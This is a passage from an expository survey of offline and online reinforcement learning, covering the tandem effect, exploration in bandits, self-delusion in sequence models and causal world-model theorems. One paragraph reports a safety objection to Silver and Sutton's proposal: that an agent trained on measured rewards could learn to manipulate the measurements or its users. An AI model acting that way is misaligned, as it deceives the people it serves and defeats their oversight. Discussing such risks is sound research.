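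But n-step targets can interfere with stitching, because they include the recorded actions between the first step and the last. In the travellers' example, a two-step target from A follows the record through B to C and gives a value of 0 instead of 0.9. The lock experiment avoided this problem by also giving the learner data with even coverage of segments of the right length. An engineer with an ordinary dataset has to choose an n large enough to limit the bias but small enough that the dataset contains good segments of that length.

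In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue that shortening the horizon can remove information that no amount of data will restore. They construct three problems in which a learner sees only segments of a fixed length. In the first, the initial action determines the final reward, but every segment starts after that action and ends before the reward. In the second, a greedy action earns 1 at each step but leads to a large penalty after the segment ends. With four greedy steps and a penalty of 10, the learner sees a return of 4, but the true return is −6. A patient policy would get 0. In the third, two routes lead to different rewards, but they look the same in the learner's description of the states until after the segment ends.

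The argument is correct for learners that ignore everything outside the segment, which is a strong assumption. An n-step target ends with an estimate of the value from then on, so it can pass a later penalty back to earlier steps if the state shows whether the penalty is coming. SHARSA also keeps a value function. The argument is more relevant to sequence models that receive only a short window of each episode. Nidadala and Guthi report no experiments, so it is unknown how often real tasks have this structure.

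### Tuning without live tests

Every method above has settings to choose, such as λ in TD3+BC, α in CQL or the number of training steps. Asadulaev and colleagues tried 12 values of the setting that balances cloning against value in TD3+BC. More weight on value improved results on low-quality datasets but worsened or did not change them on high-quality ones. The right choice therefore depends on data quality, which practitioners often do not know. Average reward is a poor guide to that quality because a few large rewards can dominate it.

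Researchers have proposed a measure of how far the recorded behaviour differs from random behaviour, taking into account the estimated values of the random actions. It can be computed without training a policy, and on three simulated robots it predicted the performance of offline methods better than simpler measures did. But the datasets in these tests came from a standard benchmark, and a company's records might differ from random behaviour in ways that have little to do with the company's goal.

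Trying many settings and keeping the best is risky if the only scores are offline estimates. The learner's own value estimates can be far too high, and the weights used in off-policy evaluation become very uneven over long sequences. Picking the highest score then adds an upward bias, as taking a maximum over actions does. If 12 policies are equally good and their estimated scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the one with the highest score will appear about 8 points better than it is, on average. Training for longer can also make a policy worse, by making it too cautious or its value estimates too optimistic. Kumar and Singh describe deciding when to stop as an open problem.

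Researchers often avoid the difficulty by testing each candidate policy in a simulator and reporting the best, but a hospital cannot try 12 treatment policies on its patients. Vladislav Kurenkov and Sergey Kolesnikov found that the number of live tests can change which method performs best, and that behavioral cloning is the better choice when only a few tests are possible.

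## What changes when a learner generates its own data

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. In each pair, one kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other along. Both received roughly the same visual stimulation, but only one controlled it. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The active kittens told the two sides apart, and the passive ones showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal needs to move itself in order to learn to guide its behaviour by sight.

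In 1970 Hein and colleagues gave each kitten active experience with one eye and passive experience with the other. The kittens passed the test when they used the eye that had been open while they walked, and failed with the other eye. This makes it unlikely that the passive kittens in the first experiment failed simply because they were afraid to move, but they may have paid less attention. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave passive kittens something interesting to watch, toy cars racing round a track, and these kittens learned to distinguish depth without walking. Attempts to confirm Held's related experiments on people wearing prisms had mixed results, and several laboratories found that people could adapt without moving themselves. The carousel experiment shows that similar visual input can lead to different learning, but it doesn't establish that control over movement is the reason.

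With computer programs, an experimenter can rule out differences in attention by training two learners on exactly the same data.

### Two networks, one stream of games

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) compares an active and a passive learner trained on the same data. Both used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each possible action in an Atari game. The networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The active learner played the game, kept its latest million transitions in memory and trained on random batches from them. The passive learner trained on the same batches in the same order, but played only when the experimenters tested it. Training lasted 200 million steps.

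The passive learner usually did much worse. Fujimoto and colleagues had already seen this with a simulated robot. Ostrovski and colleagues found it across 57 Atari games, in simpler control tasks and with a different learning algorithm, and they call it the tandem effect. Unlike the passive kitten, which had no access to the other kitten's motor commands, the passive network receives a full record of the actions, so missing information cannot explain its failure.

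The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active learner usually took. Their values for other actions were less alike, and on average they disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states. Two networks can fit the same data well and still behave differently. Suppose, for example, that the best action in some state is worth 10, an alternative is worth 9, and the active learner takes the best action 99% of the time. A network's estimates might have a typical error of 0.1 for the common action and 2 for the rare one. Weighted by how often each action occurs, the typical error is only about 0.22. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the network ranks the worse action first about 31% of the time.

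Several variations support this explanation. When the active learner took more random actions, the passive learner's score improved relative to the active one's. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference. Training the passive network more on each batch made it worse, so too little training does not explain the gap between the two learners. When the passive network learned to copy the active network's estimates for every action, including those the active learner rarely took, the gap shrank greatly and in some games disappeared.

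### A good policy that decays

The paired networks began with different weights, so the passive one might have failed because it started badly. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a single learner for a while and then copied it. They stopped training the original but let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the data from that play. The copy therefore started with a good policy and received data from that same policy. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance fell rapidly.

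In another version, they froze the memory and trained the copy on the last million transitions stored there. Performance also collapsed, though more slowly. The memory contained behaviour from many successive versions of the policy, so it probably included more of the unusual actions than a single frozen policy would produce.

### Bootstrapping makes it worse but does not cause it

One suspect was bootstrapping, which means training a value estimate towards a target that itself contains a value estimate. This is how the overestimates in offline Q-learning build up. Ostrovski and colleagues tested it by changing the passive network's targets. Normally each network computes

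r + γ · Q(s′, a*), where a* is the action it rates highest in s′

from its own estimates. In the test, the passive network used the active network's estimates for both Q and a*, so both networks trained towards identical targets. The passive network then no longer overestimated values compared with the active one. It still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games, such as Pong. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the problem, but removing the passive learner's own bootstrapping does not solve it.

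An experiment without bootstrapping supports the same conclusion. Ostrovski and colleagues used ordinary supervised learning to train a copy of a good learner to predict the returns that the frozen policy actually earned. The predictions became accurate on the recorded data, but a policy that picked the action with the highest predicted return collapsed because the predictions for rare actions were still wrong. When they started from a newly initialized network instead of the copy, the resulting policy never did better than random play.

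The gap between active and passive learners also depended on the network's width and depth. In small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the gap was smaller for wider networks and tended to be larger for deeper ones. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that a wide network can more easily treat rare actions differently from common ones, and that deep networks tend to learn simple solutions that generalise too far, though they call the explanation for depth speculative. On Atari, they had the two learners share the lower layers of their networks, which only the active learner trained. The passive learner did better the more layers were shared, and it matched the active learner when it trained only the last, linear layer.

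### How much of its own data a learner needs

Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive learner play and mixed its own transitions into its training batches. On four Atari games, the gap shrank greatly when these transitions made up 10–20% of the training data and disappeared at 50%. Each learner had a separate memory, so the mixture also drew on a larger and more varied set of gameplay data, and that variety may explain part of the improvement.

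Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on 55 Atari games in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. Two learners shared one memory and trained on the same batches, but one produced 90% of the data and the other 10%. The learner that produced 10% still did much worse, so a tenth is not a dependable threshold. The same problem affects a popular method in which ten learners take turns playing and pool their data, each producing a tenth of it. In most of the games, the learners individually did worse than a single learner with the same total amount of data. Letting the ten vote on each action often made up for the loss.

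*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later found the effect in a different kind of algorithm, DreamerV3, which learns a simulator of its environment and trains its policy on simulated experience. In 31 tasks involving simulated robots and simple games, passive learners generally did worse than the active learners whose data they used, although some improved faster at first because they had good recordings from the start. In a maze, a passive learner trained on the full dataset never reached the goal. The places on its route had a median of 54.5 visits in the data, compared with 650 for the places on the active learner's final route.

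When Chen and colleagues let the passive learner collect 2,000 steps of its own data after every 20,000 steps, its performance largely recovered. They then tried collecting data only when needed. Every 5,000 steps, they compared the simulator's error on the learner's own test runs with its error on recorded data, and collected more if the ratio exceeded 1.35. Performance was similar, with an average of 5.67% extra data. That figure excludes the test runs, which also require interaction, so the total amount of extra interaction is higher.

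Varied data can replace some of the learner's own experience. Training on only the later, more successful half of an active learner's recordings produced worse results than training on the full record. Recordings from an agent rewarded only for exploring worked well on many tasks, but for hard ones, such as making a four-legged robot run, they contained too much irrelevant data. Rewarding the agent for both exploration and the task produced better data for the running robot. Chen and colleagues recommend that people who collect expert demonstrations for robots also collect exploration data.

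These results don't show that every offline method must fail. The passive learners in the Atari experiments lacked the pessimism and penalties for departing from the data that offline algorithms include to prevent such failures. Their memory was also small, and Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues had earlier got good offline results on Atari from a learner's whole training history. Ostrovski and colleagues tried giving the passive learner a larger memory, but this mostly delayed its decline instead of preventing it. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data unless strongly restrained. The evidence for this is strongest in value learning without such restraints.

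### Why acting corrects errors

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for the way a learner's actions can correct its estimates. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 3, but the learner believes they are worth 5 and 8. It picks the second action, receives about 3, and lowers its estimate until it prefers the first. In a tandem experiment, a passive learner with the same belief may never see that reward, because the active learner, which collects the data, already ranks the two actions correctly and avoids the second.

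Underestimates do not correct themselves in this way. If the learner believes that the action worth 5 is worth only 2, it keeps choosing the one worth 3, and nothing it observes contradicts its belief. It has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions that look worse than the best one it knows.

Corrective feedback can also fail when the learner bootstraps, even if it collects its own data. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states, in which the learner goes left or right twice and receives a reward at the bottom. Every episode passes through the top state, but only some reach any given one of the four bottom states. The value at the top depends on the values below, so frequent training at the top copies errors from rarely visited states. Because the network treats some states alike, these errors can spread to others. For a family of larger trees, they prove that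 the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with depth, even when every transition is available and the network can represent the right values almost perfectly.

Their remedy, DisCor, gives more weight to transitions whose targets are likely to be accurate. On ten robot tasks and several other manipulation tasks, they report final success rates 50% higher than a standard algorithm's.

### The price of exploring

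Exploration can lower a learner's reward, but so can exploring too little, as in the two-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Suppose machine A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and machine B pays 1 with probability 0.6, and a player who doesn't know these odds has 1,000 plays. If the player tries each machine once and then always uses the one with the higher average, there is a 20% chance that A pays and B does not. In that case, the player never tries B again, because A's average stays above zero, and earns about 100 less on average than by always playing B.

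A more careful player tries each machine n times before choosing one for the remaining plays. With a normal approximation, the results are

| Tries on each machine | Chance of choosing A | Average loss over 1,000 plays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 33 |
| 100 | 8% | 16 |
| 400 | 0.2% | 40 |

With 10 tries, most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong machine, and with 400, most of it comes from the testing. The best number of tries depends on how many plays remain. Exploring on the last play has no benefit, because there are no later plays in which to use the information.

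A player can also spread the exploration out. Choosing a machine at random on 10% of plays wastes 5% of them on A, which costs 5 per 1,000 plays for as long as the player continues. Upper confidence bound methods reduce this waste by choosing the machine with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of plays so far and n is the number of tries on that machine. Suppose A has averaged 0.52 over 100 tries and B 0.40 over 10. The scores are 0.83 for A and 1.37 for B, so the player tries B. An offline learner that subtracts 1/√n instead would score A at 0.42 and B at 0.08 and choose A. Both rules respond to the same uncertainty. Adding a bonus makes sense for a player who can learn from the result, and subtracting a penalty makes sense for one who cannot.

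In a bandit, a log that someone else collected can be about as useful as the learner's own experiments, provided it contains enough tries of each arm. This changes when actions determine which states come next. Imagine a corridor of ten doors with two buttons at each door, where the right button opens it and the wrong one ends the attempt. If the log comes from coin flips, only one attempt in 1,024 gets through on average. An active learner remembers the buttons that worked, so each attempt takes it back to the furthest door it has reached, and it gets through within eleven attempts. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a general result of this kind. With S states, A actions and episodes of length H, even the best data-collecting policy chosen in advance may need on the order of

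A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, which is exponentially more than active collection needs.

### Training offline, then online

Learners often start with recorded data and then improve using data they generate themselves. The two stages favour different ways of handling uncertainty. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a two-armed bandit whose recorded data contain only one arm. Suppose the recorded arm gives an average reward of 0.5, and the learner considers every average between 0 and 1 equally likely for the other arm. The unseen arm's expected reward is also 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29. A pessimistic learner that subtracts one standard deviation values the unseen arm at 0.21 and never tries it.

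If the learner has 100 plays and can adapt, this is a poor choice. Ten tries are nearly always enough to tell an arm that pays 0.9 or 0.1 from one that pays 0.5. Trying the unseen arm and staying with it gains 40 in total if it pays 0.9, while the ten tries lose 4 if it pays 0.1. Ni therefore argues that offline training should keep the policy able to try uncertain actions when online learning will follow, and that pessimism is still appropriate when the policy will act without further learning. The problem is worse when later training samples actions from the policy. An action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, so training will usually miss it even if it is good.

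Pessimism can also make a learner abandon a good action once it goes online. Suppose the action is worth 10, but a pessimistic learner estimates it at 2. If the learner then tries a mediocre action and earns 5, it switches to that one. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position. The pessimistic method CQL began online training with a success rate of 70%, which fell to 12% after 150,000 steps and 5% after 300,000. The success rate of CalQL, a version that uses a reference policy to keep the values from becoming too low, rose from 71% to 93%. Dodeja and colleagues think pessimistic estimates probably caused CQL's decline, although they did not test this separately.

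The learner also has to combine the old data with the new. If it samples uniformly from a pool of a million old transitions and 10,000 new ones, a batch of 256 contains about three new ones. The method RLPD draws half of each batch from each dataset, so new experience affects training from the start. WSRL discards the old data after offline training and starts a new dataset by running the pretrained policy before learning resumes. This avoids storing the old data, but the results depend on how good the offline training was.

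### Learning on real robots

Starting from recorded behaviour matters more on real robots, where random actions can break things. In 2025 Jianlan Luo and colleagues published HIL-SERL, which combines demonstrations, human corrections and online reinforcement learning. They reported near-perfect success on a range of manipulation tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the robot.

Dodeja and colleagues' method, Q2RL, starts from a cloned policy and does not need the data that produced it. It first runs the clone to estimate V(s), the return the clone earns from each state. It then estimates the value of each action as

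Q(s, a) = V(s) + α · [ln π(a | s) + H(s)]

where H(s) is the entropy of the clone's choice and α is a constant, which they set to 1. If V is 5 and the clone picks one action with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2, their estimated values are 5.28 and 3.89. The formula assumes that people demonstrate better actions more often, so it also gives high values to their bad habits. During online training, the clone and a new policy each propose an action. The robot carries out the one with the higher estimated value, using a frozen value function for the clone's proposal and one that keeps learning for the new policy's.

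Dodeja and colleagues trained a robot arm on three tasks, each starting from 50 to 100 human demonstrations, with 1 to 2 hours of online interaction for the reported results. They tested each method in 20 trials per task:

- Inserting a peg: 100% success, 1.4 times the clone's rate.
- Assembling a plumbing pipe: 3.75 times the clone's rate, which with 20 trials means an improvement from 4 successes to 15.
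- Packing two parts into a tray: twice the clone's rate, with more objects in the bins than in the demonstrations.

In the pipe task, the robot mostly used the clone's actions to pick up the pipe and the new policy's actions for the precise insertion. The reported results are for the best saved version of each policy, so they are somewhat optimistic. While the robot gathered experience, a person still had to signal each success and reset the scene after each attempt.

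### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI has advanced mainly by learning from human data, that high-quality human data are running out in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitation alone cannot produce discoveries people have not yet made. They expect experience, meaning data an agent generates by interacting with its environment, to become the main source of progress and eventually to exceed human data in quantity.

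Such agents would learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations. They would act in the world through software and machines, and their rewards would come from the measured consequences of their actions instead of from a person judging an answer in advance. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. The agents might also develop ways of reasoning unlike human thought. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

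The same example suggests the reply that a learner's experience depends on what it knows at the start. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and Q2RL began with human demonstrations. Ni agrees that learning should continue through experience, but cites evidence that online fine-tuning mostly changes how likely existing behaviours are and rarely creates new ones. If so, human data would still determine much of what an agent can discover. This evidence comes largely from training with limited budgets, and Ni accepts that longer training can do more.

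Another reply is that feedback is often hard to get. A computer can check millions of proofs quickly, but a clinic may wait a year to learn whether a treatment worked, and the robot in Dodeja and colleagues' experiments needed a person beside it. The argument is therefore strongest where an agent can easily make many attempts and a program can check the results. Where feedback is slow or expensive, an agent may not collect enough experience to replace human records.

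Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements the agent is rewarded for improving. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that a sufficiently capable agent trained this way could learn to manipulate the measurements or the users instead of doing what the users want. More experience would not remove the incentive to manipulate, and might make the agent better at it.

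The tandem experiments support only part of Silver and Sutton's case. They show that a learner can need data from its own policy to correct its mistakes, even when the data it was given were good enough for another learner. They do not show that most of the data must come from its own policy, and in Chen and colleagues' simulated tasks, about a twentieth was often enough when the rest came from another agent's recordings.

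## Sequence models trained on records and then used to act

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models do this with words, and Decision Transformer does it with states, actions and returns. If the training sequences record an expert's actions, the model can also act. It samples an action from its prediction of the expert's next one, carries it out, adds the action and its result to the sequence, and predicts again.

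Training a sequence model on records of an expert's actions is behaviour cloning with a memory of earlier events. The memory should help when the expert knew something the records leave out, because earlier events may reveal it. But once the model acts, the sequence also includes its own actions, and the model may treat them as evidence of what the expert knew.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use an example with two boxes to explain the problem. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, so every record ends with a prize.

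Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that gets opened. A model trained on these records predicts the expert well. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 · ½) / (1 · ½ + 0 · ½) = 1

and the model correctly predicts a prize. Now suppose the model does the choosing. It has no information about the prize, so it picks either box with probability ½. Its choice then enters the sequence as if the expert had made it, the same formula applies, and the model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked. The true chance is one half.

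The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, do(a = 1). The choice did not depend on where the prize was, so it had the same probability c under both arrangements, and c cancels:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (c · ½) / (c · ½ + c · ½) = ½

The predicted chance of a prize is then also ½. Ortega and colleagues call the error self-delusion. A model can learn about the world from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them. They compare this distinction to how the brain sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system, which some researchers think is why people cannot tickle themselves.

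The records alone do not show which calculation is right. If a host always put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, the records would look the same, but opening a box would guarantee a prize.

### Getting stuck on the wrong arm

In the box problem the delusion affects only the model's forecast, since it wins half the time anyway. When the model chooses repeatedly, the delusion also affects its later actions. Ortega and colleagues show this with a bandit that has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert knows the best arm and picks it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with 0.1. If θ is the best arm and o is the result of a pull, the two posteriors are

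conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". They differ only in the factor P(a | θ).

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Under conditioning, arm 3 has a weight of 0.6 · 0.25 = 0.15 and each other arm has 0.1 · 0.75 = 0.075, so the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. Under intervening, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the probability falls to 8%. With conditioning, each pull of arm 3 multiplies its odds against any other arm by 6 and a failure divides them by 3, so the odds double with every failed pull.

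Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. With conditioning, one run settled on the best arm and two on wrong arms. In one of the latter two, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and earned 5 rewards. With intervention, the model tried several arms in every run and chose the best one in nearly all of the last five rounds.

The intervening model is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a well-known strategy for bandits. It draws one value of θ from the posterior and then acts as the expert would if that value were true. After the failed pull, it draws arm 3 with probability 8% and each other arm with probability 23%, so it will probably try a different arm. As evidence accumulates, the draws concentrate on one arm, so exploration declines without a separate rule. Under broad conditions, the policy converges to the expert's.

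Whether a conditioning model recovers depends on how informative the results are. If the feedback in the example were wrong 5% of the time instead of 25%, a failure would divide the odds by 19, which outweighs the factor of 6. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested this in a similar bandit over 2,000 steps in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. A slight change in the error rate of the expert or the feedback could decide whether a cloned learner matched the expert or repeated its first arm indefinitely. A learner that repeats a random first arm is right in only a fifth of episodes. Cloning worked over a wider range of feedback error rates when the expert made more mistakes. This fits the formula, because a less reliable expert's choices are weaker evidence. A learner trained on its own behaviour matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information.

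In simulated control tasks, Swamy and colleagues found that cloned policies did worse when they had access to the history. The clone that had the brake light among its inputs also repeated its last action, but those inputs included the real cause of the expert's actions. In Swamy and colleagues' tasks, the expert relied on information the learner never saw.

### Training against the delusion

If the expert is available during training, a method called counterfactual teaching removes the delusion:

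1. The trainer draws a value of θ at random and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model predicts the expert's next action and samples its own action from that prediction.
3. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the model incurs a loss of −ln P(expert's action).
4. Only the model's own action enters the sequence. The environment responds to it, and the model learns to predict such responses in the usual way.

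Suppose the model opens box 1 and, before looking inside, has to predict which box the expert would open. The model's choice did not depend on where the prize was, so the expert's answer is box 1 half the time, and the model learns to give box 1 a probability of ½. In recordings of the expert, box 1 always holds the prize when the expert opens it, so a model trained on those recordings learns to give box 1 a probability of 1.

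The procedure resembles DAgger, and Swamy and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell. But Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger's advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, while the bias from hidden information remains no matter how large the model and dataset are.

In 2021 they considered getting the same result from recordings alone an open problem. Suppose a recording begins with the expert pulling arm 2, but the model in training picks arm 3. The recording does not include the reward arm 3 would have given. Switching to another recording that begins with arm 3 does not help, because the best arm in that episode may have been different. Even a dataset of every possible sequence would have this problem.

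A learner that can interact with the environment may not need further help from the expert. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) proposes letting the imitator explore with its own policy and using that data to train a second model to infer the hidden variable from what happens. The second model then infers the hidden variable in the expert's recordings, and also while the imitator is in use.

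Another option is to retrain the model on records of its own actions. In the box problem, half of the model's choices reveal a frog, so training on them corrects the forecast. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove that repeated retraining removes self-delusion. Retraining also corrects a related error, which they illustrate with a card game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and any other sequence loses.

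Suppose the recorded players chose at random. Half of those who started with hearts won, but only a quarter of those who started with diamonds did, because the rest later picked a heart. Two thirds of the winners started with hearts, so a model that samples actions from the winning games also starts with hearts two thirds of the time, even though it would always complete the three diamonds if it started with one. It makes its first move as if a random player would make the later ones, and wins 67% of its games instead of 100%. If the model is repeatedly retrained on its own games and samples from the wins each time, the chance that it starts with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in the limit, this process reaches the best policy.

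### When conditioning is safe

Conditioning and intervening give the same answer when nothing relevant is hidden. For example, if a label on the box shows where the prize is, the model's choice adds no information about its location. The two answers differ only slightly when the observations reveal the hidden facts well enough.

A language model may treat its own earlier output as evidence, depending on the conversation. The model's words are actions and the user's words are observations, but both enter the context as the same kind of text. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author had usually seen the paper, so the model may take its own guess as evidence and go on to treat Maxwell as the author. This problem doesn't arise if the context includes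 the paper's title page, because the model can get the author's name from it.

The delusion also disappears if the expert initially knew no more than the model. Suppose the expert did not know where the prize was, opened a box at random, and opened the other one if the first held a frog. The expert's first choice then has probability ½ under either arrangement, so P(a | θ) cancels without any correction. A clone of this expert opens a box, looks inside and responds correctly. Ordinary cloning may therefore be enough to learn from records of experiments, as long as the experimenter's choices depended only on what the records show.

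### Cloning an experimenter

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested this with five variables, A to E. Each episode has a new causal graph, in which a variable may be a weighted sum of one or two others plus noise. A final step shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size. The agent gets five steps to experiment. In each, it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and sees how all five respond. It then has to make a named variable as large as possible.

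The expert in the recordings started with a random variable, intervened on all five variables in order, worked out the causal graph and took the best action. The agent learned only by behavioral cloning on recordings in which D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E. The network had separate inputs and actions for each variable, so it had no built-in information that D could behave like the others.

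The agent nevertheless earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen and colleagues checked whether simpler rules could explain its choices:

- repeat the experiment that gave the target variable its highest value
- pick the experiment that changed the target most, and reverse its sign if the change was negative
- pick the variable most strongly correlated with the target in the data from the experiments, with or without controlling for the others

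These rules often agree with the expert, but not always. Suppose E starts at 0, setting A to 4 raises it to 5, and setting D to 4 lowers it to −1.6. Both rules based on single experiments choose A. But the shrinking step shrank −8 to −1.6, so setting D to −4 would raise E to 8 (ignoring noise). The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched those of any simpler rule.

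Agents that had no experimental phase during the test, or could only watch the variables without setting them, did much worse. Less varied recordings also hurt performance. The main training data contained 1,277 graph shapes. With 428 shapes the agent generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting.

In a version with ten variables, only five were relevant in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The agent learned to experiment once on each relevant variable and leave the rest alone, even for combinations of five that never appeared in training. This went beyond repeating a fixed routine, though the agent did not have to decide which variables to test.

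These results fit the theory of self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues consider experts who act on hidden knowledge, while this expert acts on the results of experiments that are in the recordings. The recordings are passive data for the agent, but they contain interventions and their outcomes. They do not have to show how D affects E in the test, because the agent learns from them how to find this out by intervening.

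### Explanations and a language model

Lampinen and colleagues also used a harder task, in which the agent saw pictures of objects and got a reward for picking the one that was unique in colour, shape or texture. The relevant feature changed between episodes. The agent could experiment by changing one feature of an object and then picking an object to see whether it earned a reward. During training, the agent also had to predict short explanations, such as a statement that shape was the correct feature. Without these explanations, it learned and generalised much less well.

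Explanations can also resolve ambiguities in the data. In another test, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. When each feature was later unique to a different object, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations provided the kind of outside assumption that Ortega and colleagues said was necessary when data are confounded. But they have to be correct, since the same rewards would fit a wrong explanation equally well.

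The researchers then described a simplified version of the task in words to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example episodes in which the correct feature was always one of the same two, while in the test it was a third. Chinchilla could solve the test episodes only when the examples contained explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and did so most reliably when they contained both. It still did far better than chance when a fourth object was added to the final choice.

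The success depended on the examples in the prompt. The researchers sampled ten candidate prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar features. The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture. Performance dropped drastically when the expert instead stopped testing after finding the answer and texture was the new feature. None of those examples included a test of texture or more than one failed experiment.

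Chinchilla also picked from a list of possible actions and was given a demonstration of the right procedure, so the test does not show whether a language model can design experiments in an unfamiliar setting. The model dates from 2022, and many later systems have been trained extensively on their own outputs, so the result is better evidence of what a model can learn from text prediction alone than of how well current models experiment.

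### What robust decisions reveal about cause and effect

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must learn something about causes to do well across a wide enough range of environments. In the paper's setting, the agent makes one decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and on a set of variables linked by a causal graph. The environment then changes through interventions, which may fix a variable, shift it or swap its values, or choose among such changes at random. The agent receives a description of the change but cannot retrain. Its regret is the difference between its expected score and the best possible expected score.

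If the agent has no regret under any such change, its decisions almost always determine the whole causal graph, with all its probabilities, for the variables that influence the score. The proof finds the points where the best decision switches. In the earlier drug example, treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 80% if the drug causes recovery, and 50% if recovery causes people to take the drug. Suppose an agent must predict whether an unseen patient will recover. With probability q a doctor gives this patient the drug, and otherwise an accident rules out recovery. The chance of recovery is q · p, where p is the unknown recovery rate under treatment, so the agent should predict recovery when q · p is above ½. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, and the drug causes recovery. If p were 0.5, the agent would not predict recovery at any q below 1.

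If the agent's regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model. If the agent can lose up to 0.1 by predicting wrongly, it might switch at any q for which q · p is between 0.45 and 0.55. A switch at q = 0.625 then means only that p is between 0.72 and 0.88. For small regrets, the error generally grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

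The theorem applies however the agent learned, so it limits every kind of passive learning. If the training data do not determine the causal structure, no method can use them alone to produce an agent that handles all these changes. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained got the missing information from their own experiments.

The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot see. It also requires that the best decision depend on the environment and that the decision not affect the variables behind the score. This last condition holds for a diagnosis or a forecast but not for a course of treatment, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. An agent that copes with only a few real changes, such as a move to another hospital, may have learned much less about cause and effect.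 The theorem is therefore compatible with the finding that models using every available feature outperformed those using only causal features in new domains.

### World models in agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. Here the environment stays the same and the goals change. A world model, in their sense, gives the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state. The agent has to achieve goals with up to n steps in sequence, and its success rate on each goal has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. From its choices alone, an outsider can then estimate every P with an error of at most

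√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 when n is 51 and 0.033 when n is 501. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 501. But the probabilities of rare events can remain unknown. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at n = 501 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.002, twice the probability.

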